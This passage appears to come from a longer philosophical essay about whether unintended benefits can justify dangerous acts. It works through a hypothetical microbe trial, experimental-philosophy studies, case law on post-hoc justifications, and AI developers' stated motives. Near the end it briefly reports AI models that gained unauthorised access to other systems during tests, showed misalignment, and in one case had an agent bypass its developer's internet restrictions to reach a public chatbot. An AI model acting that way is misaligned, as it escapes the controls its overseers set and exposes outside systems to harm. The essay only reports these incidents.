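Walen illustrates this by treating an intention as a plan that covers what to do if things turn out differently. Suppose two doctors give the same large dose of morphine, one to relieve pain and the other to kill, and the patient unexpectedly survives without pain. The first doctor has succeeded, but the second has failed and must think about what to do next. Walen says it would be a "wild coincidence" if they acted alike in every such situation. Likewise, Charlie might shoot Ben again after the first shot had saved Ana.

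A supporter of the deeds view can take all of this into account, because it concerns how much harm to expect. Suppose that the field trial takes place in ten monthly stages, and that the prize goes to whoever completes all ten. Each stage carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100 people, so it adds 0.01 expected deaths. After the first stage, a laboratory result will show whether the microbe can produce the treatment. There is a 1 in 10 chance that it can, and in that case the remaining stages will produce it. An owner who wants only the treatment will stop if the result is bad. An owner who wants only the prize will carry on. Their expected deaths are:

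- stopping after a bad result: 0.01 + (1/10 × 0.09) = 0.019
- carrying on regardless: 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1

Both owners can expect to save 100 lives, but the one who wants the prize exposes the town to more than five times the danger. The extra danger brings no benefit, because it all comes from stages he runs after learning that there will be no treatment. A deeds theorist should say that those later stages are unjustified.

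She does not have to say that it was wrong for him to start, since he could have started and then stopped. It would be odd for him to cite his own stubbornness as a reason against starting, as though he had no control over it. For an official deciding whether to license the trial, though, his stubbornness is a fact about the project, like a weak seal on the tank.

Precautions raise the same issue. A second seal might halve the chance of an accident but take a month to fit, and a rival could win the prize in the meantime. The owner who wants the prize has a reason to skip the seal. The owner who wants the treatment lacks that reason, but she might skip it out of compassion if she believes that patients will die for every month she delays, while a profit-seeking owner might fit it to avoid being sued. So we cannot assume that better motives make a trial safer.

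We can predict the danger from how the owner would respond to new information, which does not always match what he ultimately wants. The conditional owner wants only the prize but would not endanger a town for that alone, so he would stop after a bad result, just as the owner who wants the treatment would. A contract that automatically ended the trial after a bad result would have the same effect even if the owner had no scruples. Once we know what somebody will do in each situation, we learn nothing more about the danger from his motive, so a deeds theorist has no further use for it.

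Walen applies a similar standard to Deborah. He calls Charlie a "somewhat dangerous tool" and compares encouraging him to firing tear gas at a riot, which can be permissible if it is likely to reduce overall harm and no safer method is available. By the same standard, a town that needed the treatment badly enough might accept an untrustworthy owner.

### The chairman and the shelter volunteer

Psychologists and philosophers have also tested how ordinary people judge agents who know about an effect but do not care about it. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a vice-president tells a company chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and the environment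 suffers. Other participants read the same story, except that the programme helped the environment.

In the harmful version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but in the helpful version only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar pattern when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill. Across both experiments, participants gave the agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad but 1.4 for praise when it was good. In *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project published in 2018, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the chairman experiment with about 8,000 people and found an even bigger difference.

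The chairman in the helpful version is an indifferent agent, and his low score for praise resembles Gardner's rule that good effects count only for people who intended them. But Knobe did not ask whether either programme was justified. In the helpful version nobody suffers, so there is nothing to justify, and in the harmful version the only benefit is profit. Someone who holds the deeds view can agree that the chairman deserves no praise for helping.

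Knobe's findings may be more awkward for double effect. The two chairmen have the same attitude to the environment, so participants seem to have let the badness of the result affect whether they called it intentional. If that also happens when we decide what somebody *intended*, we cannot use the intention as independent evidence that the act was wrong. This is open to doubt because, as Scanlon notes, "intentionally" can mean merely that people knew what they were doing, whereas double effect depends on what they were aiming at. Yet both chairmen knew what would happen, so this wider sense does not explain why participants judged them differently either.

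In *Tainted Altruism* (2014), the psychologists George Newman and Daylian Cain studied how people judge those who do some good for selfish reasons. In one of their four experiments, a man volunteers at a woman's workplace in the hope of winning her over. Participants thought less of him if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked in a coffee shop, even though only the shelter's visitors were in need. Other experiments showed the same pattern in judgements of businesses that made money from charitable work.

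Newman and Cain attribute this to the comparisons people make. People compare the volunteer with somebody who helps without wanting anything in return, but they don't think to ask why the man in the coffee shop isn't helping the homeless. Participants judged a company running a charity campaign more favourably when the researchers reminded them that it could have given nothing.

Intuitions of this kind are good evidence of how the public, or a jury, is likely to react to a firm that does good for money, but not that the firm acted wrongly. Few people would want the volunteer to move to the coffee shop, and an opinion that changes when someone mentions an obvious alternative was probably not carefully considered. The studies also leave out the danger to bystanders, which is why the field trial needs a justification.

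A better test would describe two owners who run the same dangerous trial with the same odds, then ask participants whether each was justified in running it and, separately, how much each was to blame. The researchers would also have to tell participants that both owners would buy the same seals and stop after the same bad result. Otherwise, participants who object to the owner who wants the prize might do so only because they expect him to be more careless.

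## When courts accept reasons offered after the fact

If the field trial killed people, the firm's lawyers would cite the treatment as a justification, even if the owner had never thought about it. The townspeople might object that the firm found this reason only once it needed a defence. Courts hear the same objection about government agencies, police officers and employers, and their response varies by area of law.

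### Four kinds of late reason

Suppose the owner ran the trial for the sake of the treatment but told everyone she wanted the prize, so that rivals would not copy her research. The treatment is an *unstated* reason. It is an *unused* reason for the indifferent owner, who knew about the treatment but acted only for the prize, and an *overlooked* reason for the unknowing owner, whose copy of the report lay unread on her desk. If the trial happened to produce a cure for an unrelated disease, which nobody could have predicted, the cure is an *unforeseeable* reason.

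| Late reason | Deeds view, going by the available evidence | Reasons view in its simplest form |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | Counts | Counts |
| Unused | Counts | Does not count |
| Overlooked | Counts, if the evidence includes what the owner could easily have found out | Does not count |
| Unforeseeable | Does not count | Does not count |

What the owner *said* doesn't matter on either view, but courts often consider it, partly because people's words are evidence of what they were thinking, and partly because some decision-makers owe the public an explanation.

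### Agencies must stand by the reasons they gave

American judges are strictest with federal agencies, under a rule from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The case was about the reorganisation of a utility holding company. While the Commission was considering the company's plans, the managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, which would have given them more than a tenth of the new company's common stock under the final plan. The Commission accepted that the managers had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but it made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest. It said it was only applying principles that courts had already set for trustees and others in positions of trust.

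The justices found that those principles did not stop directors from trading in their own company's shares. The Commission then argued instead that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that its long experience of such cases justified a stern rule. The majority agreed that Congress had given the Commission broad powers to prevent abuses of this kind. But the Commission had not relied on its experience when it made the order, and the majority judged the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

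Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the commissioners had obviously drawn on their experience. Even if he was right, the majority's rule would exclude the argument, because nothing in the record showed that the order was based on it. In this respect the rule is stricter than the reasons view, which accepts unstated reasons.

The majority's main concern was who should make the decision. Congress had asked the Commission to judge what was fair to investors. If judges upheld the order on a ground the commissioners had never assessed, the judges would be setting the policy themselves. Appeal courts do uphold a lower court's decision when the result is right but the reasoning is wrong, because sending the case back for the same judge to reach the same result would be wasteful.

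Black thought that sending this case back was no less wasteful, since the Commission could simply reword its decision. He was largely right about what would happen. When the case returned in 1947, the US Supreme Court noted that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time it upheld the order. The first ruling still served a purpose if the commissioners really reconsidered, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether they did or just reworded the decision.

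An agency can also give a reason at the proper time that is a *pretext*, meaning a reason given to hide the real one. In March 2018, the US Secretary of Commerce announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Department of Justice wanted the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act.

The department's internal papers suggested otherwise. The Secretary had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that time mentioned voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Officials tried to get two other parts of the government to request the data before the Secretary approached the Attorney General himself. Commerce staff then helped write the Department of Justice's letter asking for the question.

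In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the US Supreme Court (2019) concluded that the voting-rights explanation, the only one the Secretary had given, "seems to have been contrived". The justices sent the decision back to the department, although they did not hold that the question itself was unlawful and had found his explanation reasonable at face value. The explanation failed because it was not why he had acted, much as the reasons view would require. But the majority also said that officials may have political aims they do not mention, and that courts may not reject a stated reason just because there were also unstated ones.

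Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He feared that opponents would accuse every administration of pretext, and that courts would face endless searches of officials' files. Here the parties had added more than 12,000 pages of internal papers to the record. The ruling also left the department little time to offer a new explanation. SCOTUSblog reported that the department was free to try again, but had told the justices that it needed to finalise the questionnaire by the end of the month.

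### Television aerials and a military college

Judges are much easier on Congress. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) is an extreme example. A 1984 statute required cable television operators to get a local franchise, but exempted systems that served only buildings with a common owner or manager and did not use public land. Operators who ran wires between separately owned buildings complained that the distinction was irrational. An appeal court could not think of a reason for it and asked the Federal Communications Commission, which offered nothing beyond a suggestion one of the court's judges had already made.

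The US Supreme Court supplied reasons of its own. Tenants who share a landlord might bargain with the operator through him. In a block with many owners, the first operator to put a dish on one roof could connect the neighbouring buildings so cheaply that no competitor could match its prices. The justices called it "constitutionally irrelevant" whether Congress had thought of any of this. They upheld the distinction because the reasons for it were arguable, and said it did not matter if the assumptions behind them were mistaken.

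The test in *Beach* is more lenient than the deeds view, which requires a benefit to be real or at least likely on the evidence. Under *Beach*, an economic regulation survives if somebody can plausibly imagine a benefit from it. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, thought that such a test amounted to no review at all. The majority defended it as keeping judges from second-guessing the wisdom of economic policy. That is a reason to trust legislators, but it doesn't explain what justifies an act.

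The same deference once protected laws that discriminated against women. In 1948, the US Supreme Court upheld a Michigan law that denied bartending licences to women, except the wives and daughters of male bar owners. The justices refused to consider whether the law existed because male bartenders wanted to keep the trade to themselves. By the time of *United States v. Virginia* (1996), a government that treated the sexes differently had to offer a justification that was "genuine, not hypothesized or invented post hoc in response to litigation".

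The Virginia Military Institute, a state college, admitted only men. Virginia argued that some students learn better in single-sex colleges and that having one made its system more diverse. Nobody in the case disputed that single-sex education has benefits or that diversity can be good for the public. A majority of the justices considered whether Virginia had ever kept women out in order to promote diversity. The state had founded the college in 1839, when people thought higher education dangerous for women, and by the mid-1970s all four of its public women's colleges had begun to admit men. They decided that diversity was not the state's actual purpose.

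A supporter of the deeds view might have reached the same verdict without asking about purposes. A state whose only single-sex public college is for men gives women no extra choice, so the benefit Virginia claimed was smaller than it seemed. The history was evidence of this limited benefit as well as of the state's purpose.

### What an arresting officer knew

Police officers fall between agencies and legislators in how readily courts accept their after-the-fact reasons. One night in November 1997, Jerome Alford pulled up behind a broken-down car in Washington State with his headlights flashing alternately, and started helping the passengers change a tyre. He hurried away when a patrol officer arrived. The officer stopped him, saw handcuffs and a police scanner in his car, and suspected him of posing as a policeman. Sergeant Gerald Devenpeck then noticed that Alford was recording their conversation,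 and arrested him for that. A state court had already held that recording the police at a traffic stop was not a crime.

Alford sued. An appeal court held that the officers could not defend the arrest by pointing to impersonation or obstruction, because those offences were not closely related to the one Devenpeck had named. In *Devenpeck v. Alford* (2004), the US Supreme Court rejected that limit and held that an arrest is lawful if the facts the officer knew gave him good enough grounds to suspect some crime, whatever crime he had in mind. It left the lower court to decide whether there were such grounds.

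Under this rule, facts an officer knew can justify an arrest even if he acted for another reason, but facts he didn't know cannot. A constable who knew about a felony but fired out of spite, the case *Dadson* left open, would therefore meet this part of the American test. But the justices were deciding when an arrest violates the Constitution, not when an officer has a defence to a crime.

They argued, on practical grounds, that if an arrest's lawfulness depended on the officer's stated reason, a veteran who named the right offence would make a lawful arrest, while a novice who knew the same facts but named the wrong one would not. They also argued that officers have no constitutional duty to say why they are arresting someone, so if courts held them to their explanations, officers would stop giving any or would recite every offence for which there might conceivably be grounds.

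### Misconduct discovered after a dismissal

Employers sometimes learn of a good reason to dismiss someone only after doing so. The leading English case on such reasons is *Boston Deep Sea Fishing and Ice Company v Ansell* (1888). As the Court of Appeal described it in *Cavenagh v William Evans Limited* (2012), a company sued its managing director over secret commissions, and he claimed damages for wrongful dismissal. The company defeated his claim by relying on gross misconduct that it discovered only after the lawsuit began.

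The rule makes sense if we treat the claim as contractual. An employee who has already given his employer grounds to dismiss him on the spot has no right to notice, so being dismissed without it deprives him of nothing he was owed. The stakes can still be large. PJH Law's *Wrongful Dismissal and Reinstatement* describes two executives who lost shares worth more than £1 million because of a summary dismissal. Their employer used the *Boston* rule to defeat their claim.

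The rule can also help an employer with a poor motive. Freer's *Summary Dismissal* discusses a case in which an employer dismissed a senior manager for misconduct after looking for a pretext. The court had to decide whether the manager's conduct was serious enough, regardless of whether the search for it was honourable.

The *Boston* rule did not help the employer in *Cavenagh*. The company had ended Mr Cavenagh's employment under a clause that promised him pay in place of notice, then learned of earlier misconduct and refused to pay. Thompsons Solicitors explain that he won because the company already owed him the money as a debt, and the rule is a defence only to claims for damages.

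Since 1971, British employees have also been able to complain that a dismissal was *unfair*, even if it did not break the contract. In *W Devis and Sons Ltd v Atkins* (1977), a company dismissed the manager of an abattoir for refusing to buy most of its animals directly from farmers, and later found out about misconduct. According to Brightmine's *Unfair dismissal*, the House of Lords held that fairness depends on what the employer knew or should have known when it decided to dismiss. Misconduct discovered later could not make the dismissal fair, but it could reduce the manager's compensation, even to nothing, because the Lords thought it wrong to compensate somebody who had suffered no injustice.

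American discrimination law contains a similar compromise. The casenote *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Company* (1996) tells how Christine McKennon, aged 62, lost her job after thirty years with the company. The company said it was cutting staff, and she said the reason was her age. The company later found misconduct for which it could lawfully have dismissed her. The Supreme Court assumed that age had been the only reason and allowed her claim to go ahead. KMM (1995) quotes the Court's explanation that an employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have".

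The misconduct still limited what she could recover. According to LexPlug, the employee is usually not reinstated and receives back pay only up to the day the employer discovered the misconduct. O'Brien notes in *The Law of After-Acquired Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases* that the employer must first show that it would have dismissed the employee for the misconduct anyway. These limits reflect the statute's purposes of deterring discrimination and compensating its victims. An employer that could escape liability by searching a victim's past for misconduct would have less reason not to discriminate.

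### From public decisions to private dangers

The *Chenery* majority wanted the people in charge to weigh the relevant considerations before they acted. The townspeople want the same from anyone who puts them in danger, and more urgently, because an agency can withdraw a bad order but a fatal accident can't be undone. This need for forethought is a good reason to reject overlooked reasons, like those of the unknowing owner, who never weighed the treatment at all. But it is not a good reason to reject unused ones, like those of an indifferent owner who studied the odds and satisfied himself that the trial was worth the danger.

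It also matters who has the authority to do the weighing. Congress had given that job to the Commission, but nobody in the town gave it to the firm. An official who licenses such trials is in a better position to follow *Chenery*, because she can send back an application that gives poor reasons and make the firm produce better ones before anyone is in danger. People may die if the delay postpones a useful treatment, so Black's complaint about pointless redrafting still has some force.

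The point about accountability applies less fully to private owners. Agencies exercise public power and have to explain how they use it, while owners may generally do as they like with their property without explaining why. Stevens relied on a similar freedom in *Beach*. He thought that a landlord could presumably put up an aerial for his own building as he saw fit, but that the presumption no longer applied once he used it to sell television to people on other properties. A microbe may also spread beyond its owner's property and into a town, so the neighbours can reasonably expect to hear the owner's reasons while they still have time to object.

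Even so, a firm may have taken a worthwhile risk without explaining why. A criminal court that followed *Chenery* would convict the owner who acted for the treatment if she had left her purpose out of the company's papers, and neither the deeds view nor the reasons view supports that. Nobody goes to prison when judges set aside an agency's order, and it is much harder to defend punishing someone for leaving a good reason unstated.

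Pretext is as common in business as in government, and a reason's late appearance is evidence of it. Suppose that half of the firms that claim a public benefit after an accident really did act for it. Suppose also that nine in ten of those firms mentioned the benefit in their papers beforehand, while only one in ten of the others did. If a firm's papers never mention the benefit, the chance that it acted for it is:

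- (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

The silence lowers the chance from 50 per cent to 10. But firms can learn what courts look for, as the justices expected the police to do. If nine in ten of the other firms also started mentioning a public benefit in their papers, a mention would leave the chance at 50 per cent. Courts would then need better evidence, such as whether the firm had paid for the research the treatment would require.

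Timing also matters on the deeds view, because it affects how far a court can trust an estimate of the benefit. Scientists who put the odds of a treatment at 1 in 10 before the trial had no deaths to justify when they made the estimate. An estimate that the firm commissions after the accident deserves more suspicion, even if it uses only evidence that was available earlier.

A court judging an accident that has already happened has no decision to send back. It can still take an approach something like the one in *Devis* and *McKennon*, holding that the conduct was wrong but letting facts discovered later affect the consequences. For example, a judge might give an owner a lighter sentence because her unjustified trial led to a cure. Westen's community, which shows its relief by withholding part of a penalty, would have a reason to approve.

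The employment cases are a poor model for compensation, though. Ansell and the abattoir manager lost money because of their own misconduct, whereas the townspeople have done nothing wrong, and most of the people a new cure would save live somewhere else. If the trial injured a man in the town and later led to a cure that helped strangers, that would be no reason to pay him less.

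## What AI developers have said about benefits, dangers and their own motives

Statements AI developers made before they had anything to defend help show whether curing diseases was an original reason for developing dangerous AI or one added later. The most relevant companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk started. All five train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and some of their leaders have been explaining their reasons for more than a decade.

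### Benefits they cited, and when

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis used to describe the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The company's April 2018 charter repeated this aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Neither document mentions disease, but when OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, its foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

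Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he started out as a biologist who hoped to treat diseases that had affected him and his family. He writes that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. If so, he had the medical reason seven years before he and his co-founders started Anthropic in 2021. He wrote this account in November 2026, when he had a good deal to defend, but his doctorate in biophysics and his earlier work at Stanford's medical school support it.

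Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long account of AI's benefits, in October 2024, more than a year after Anthropic first released Claude. He predicted that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years the biological progress that would otherwise take fifty to a hundred. He also explained why Anthropic had said little about benefits until then. It did not want to sound like a propagandist, and he thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depended more on what people chose to do. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic took its risks for the sake of cures, because it implies that many of the cures would have come without Anthropic.

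Meta and xAI have put less emphasis on medicine. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, wrote in July 2025 that he wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, run a separate philanthropy that aims to cure, prevent or manage all diseases. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, the company said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe.

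A promise to benefit humanity covers almost any good result, so an early promise of this kind tells us little. The narrower claim about disease came early for Amodei, if we accept his recollection, and for DeepMind, which was entering competitions to predict the shapes of proteins by 2018, four years before ChatGPT. For the others it came later or was less central. Still, the leaders of all five companies must have known, when they trained their current models, that AI might help medicine, so none of them is in the position of the unknowing owner of the field trial. It is still an open question which of the other owners they resemble.

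### Dangers they acknowledged

Several of these people also wrote about the danger early on. In 2011, an interviewer asked Legg how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction. He said the chance within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped to found OpenAI ten months later. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he also incorporated xAI that month.

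In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zuckerberg did not sign, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed such fears. In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg was a little more cautious, conceding that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns".

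Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Musk said in 2024 that the chance was about 10 or 20 per cent, and that he thought the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. Hassabis has said only that the risk is not zero and probably not negligible.

These figures cover all AI development, so they are not equivalent to the 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in the field trial. Judging one company requires an estimate of the danger that company adds. Amodei also objects to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks developers and governments can make it very small by choosing well. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making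 the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, good choices by a single company can reduce the risk far less than Amodei hopes.

All five companies had published safety frameworks by 2025, setting out how they would test for catastrophic dangers and respond to them. The first frameworks were voluntary, but more recent ones are also written to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers catastrophic risks under a transparency statute and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. When a company describes a danger because a statute requires it, the description shows that the company knows about the danger, but not that it would have cared about it without the requirement.

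The same caution applies to Anthropic's filing to go public. In January 2026, Amodei had published an essay that Kahn recommended more for its remedies than its warnings (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, 2026). In October the company told prospective investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside Anthropic shared this concern. Nolan reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages are about risks to the business, including the possibility that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Mills reports that Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

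The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought these warnings too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both descriptions can be accurate, because most of those 94 pages concern matters such as competition, contracts and the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Every company that sells shares must list its risks, and a full list helps protect it from later lawsuits, so the filing is weak evidence of how much Anthropic's directors worry. But it would make it very hard for them to deny that they were aware of the danger, and awareness is the first thing the American definition of recklessness requires.

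### Money, rivals and control

The most candid evidence about motives concerns OpenAI, largely because Musk, one of its founders, sued it in 2024 and the case made private emails and diaries public. No lawsuit has exposed as many of the other four companies' early private documents, so OpenAI's motives may look worse only because we can see more of them.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This motive concerns a rival, but it could be public-spirited if Altman believed that Google would be more dangerous or less generous. In September 2017, during negotiations about who would run a for-profit OpenAI, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who worked closely with both men, could not tell what they wanted. He told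 Musk in an email that he feared Musk would end up with absolute control over AGI. In the same email he told Altman that he did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

The diary belonged to Greg Brockman, another founder. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, he acknowledged in a November 2017 entry that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation a few months later. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, cited the entry in January 2026 when she let the case go to trial. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had pushed for a for-profit arm in 2017, on the condition that he control it.

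The trial was supposed to decide whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had broken it (Fortune, 2026). It decided neither, because after three weeks of testimony a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Even a verdict for Musk would not have shown that OpenAI built AI for money. Brockman's entry suggests that he was worried about being misleading about the company's legal form, and people can want a for-profit company to get rich or to attract investors who will pay for computers.

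DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, then spent years trying and failing to win more independence. Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, but xAI had dropped that status by May 2024. Google and Meta are ordinary companies, and their chief executives have spoken openly about the AI race. Sundar Pichai told investors in 2024 that for Google the risk of investing too little in AI was much greater than the risk of investing too much. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Both men were talking about what is good for the business, and neither was asked to justify endangering anyone, so we should not treat their remarks as complete statements of motive.

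Anthropic has gone further than the others to give its public purpose legal weight. It explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its specific purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and help choose the board. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

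It is uncertain how much this restrains the profit motive. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees cannot control day-to-day decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors. The founders' pledge weakens one selfish motive, since they would keep only a fifth of any gains, but it does not address the wish for influence or prestige. Giving away money would not make them less famous, and together they hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

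The filing also shows how commercial and safety aims can conflict. Mills notes Anthropic's admission that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Many researchers regard recursive self-improvement as one of the most dangerous things a developer could pursue.

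### Revenue and a lead as means

Developers answer that money and a leading position are means to a good end. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns and said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Zuckerberg answered differently in 2024, presenting Meta's open release of its models as good for both the world and Meta. He argued that Meta could release them openly because its business did not depend on selling access to them.

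Amodei's version, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is the most developed. He argues that a successful company that takes safety seriously can publish its methods for others to copy, and that it attracts talented people, which pushes competitors to match its practices. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He thinks the strategy works best for the company in front, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

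On this account, Anthropic seeks profit as a means to a further aim, as someone might work for wages to feed her children. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's lead pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what is needed. He also points out that Amodei himself admits a company in second place could still have some of the good influence.

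Mowshowitz objects to the strategy, not to Amodei's sincerity. A person can sincerely pursue a good end by means that do not serve it. But if a company keeps choosing the means after they have stopped serving the end, outsiders have some reason to suspect that it wants the means for their own sake. In its charter, OpenAI addresses one such case by promising that if a safety-minded rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping. A company that wanted only to win would not want to keep that promise, but it could easily make it, since the situation may never arise.

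Amodei has made a similar promise. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He resembles the conditional owner of the field trial, except that he says he wants the benefits too, and his condition is about safety rather than cures. His stated reasons for carrying on are also mixed, and include the great benefits of AI, the belief that safe AI is possible, and the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first. Any one of these might be enough for him, and he does not say in his essay whether he would continue for the sake of medicine alone.

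### Where the money and staff go

A company's spending could be better evidence of its aims than what its leaders write, but published accounts seldom separate medical work from the rest. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports results for its main services, its cloud business and a group of "Other Bets". Meta divides its business into its apps and its virtual-reality work. Alphabet owns a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also leads. Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025, when Alphabet spent around $90 billion on data centres and other capital projects. The ratio of the two sums, less than 1 per cent, is misleading because the same data centres serve scientists, advertisers and people who want help with their homework.

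Anthropic's spending is just as hard to divide by motive. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. A general model trained with that computing power could help both a chemist and an insurance company. An owner might sensibly build such a model and sell it to everyone, whether they wanted cures or profit.

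Developers' motives would be easier to judge from work that medicine needs but the market does not reward, such as trials of drugs that no company can patent. OpenAI's foundation has promised money for curing diseases, and Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Such large gifts are some evidence of concern, but they come from the proceeds of the risky business and do not show that the donors entered it in order to give.

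### The pauses of 2026

Four times in 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic announced that it had held back some of its own work.

| Announced | Developer | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed |
| August | OpenAI | Some training | Misaligned behaviour in unreleased models |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An AI agent that got round internet restrictions |
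| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a persistent model had more opportunities to do things its users did not want. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and paused again in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as intended. Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios observed that neither company was stopping, and that the frontier companies had instead signed a joint letter about "pacing".

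The September pause went further. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. All three of its pauses followed signs of trouble. An owner who cared only about profit might have paused too, since a model that escapes its developer's control can lead to lawsuits and new regulation.

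Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company delayed the start of training from November until January at the earliest to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly stronger model to help build the next one.

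Anthropic had other reasons to want to look careful. It had gone public only eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters, and a coalition of critics had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Nolan also mentions rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This suggests another possible reason for wanting to guard the next model more closely, though it doesn't contradict Amodei, because a discovery is not a security incident.

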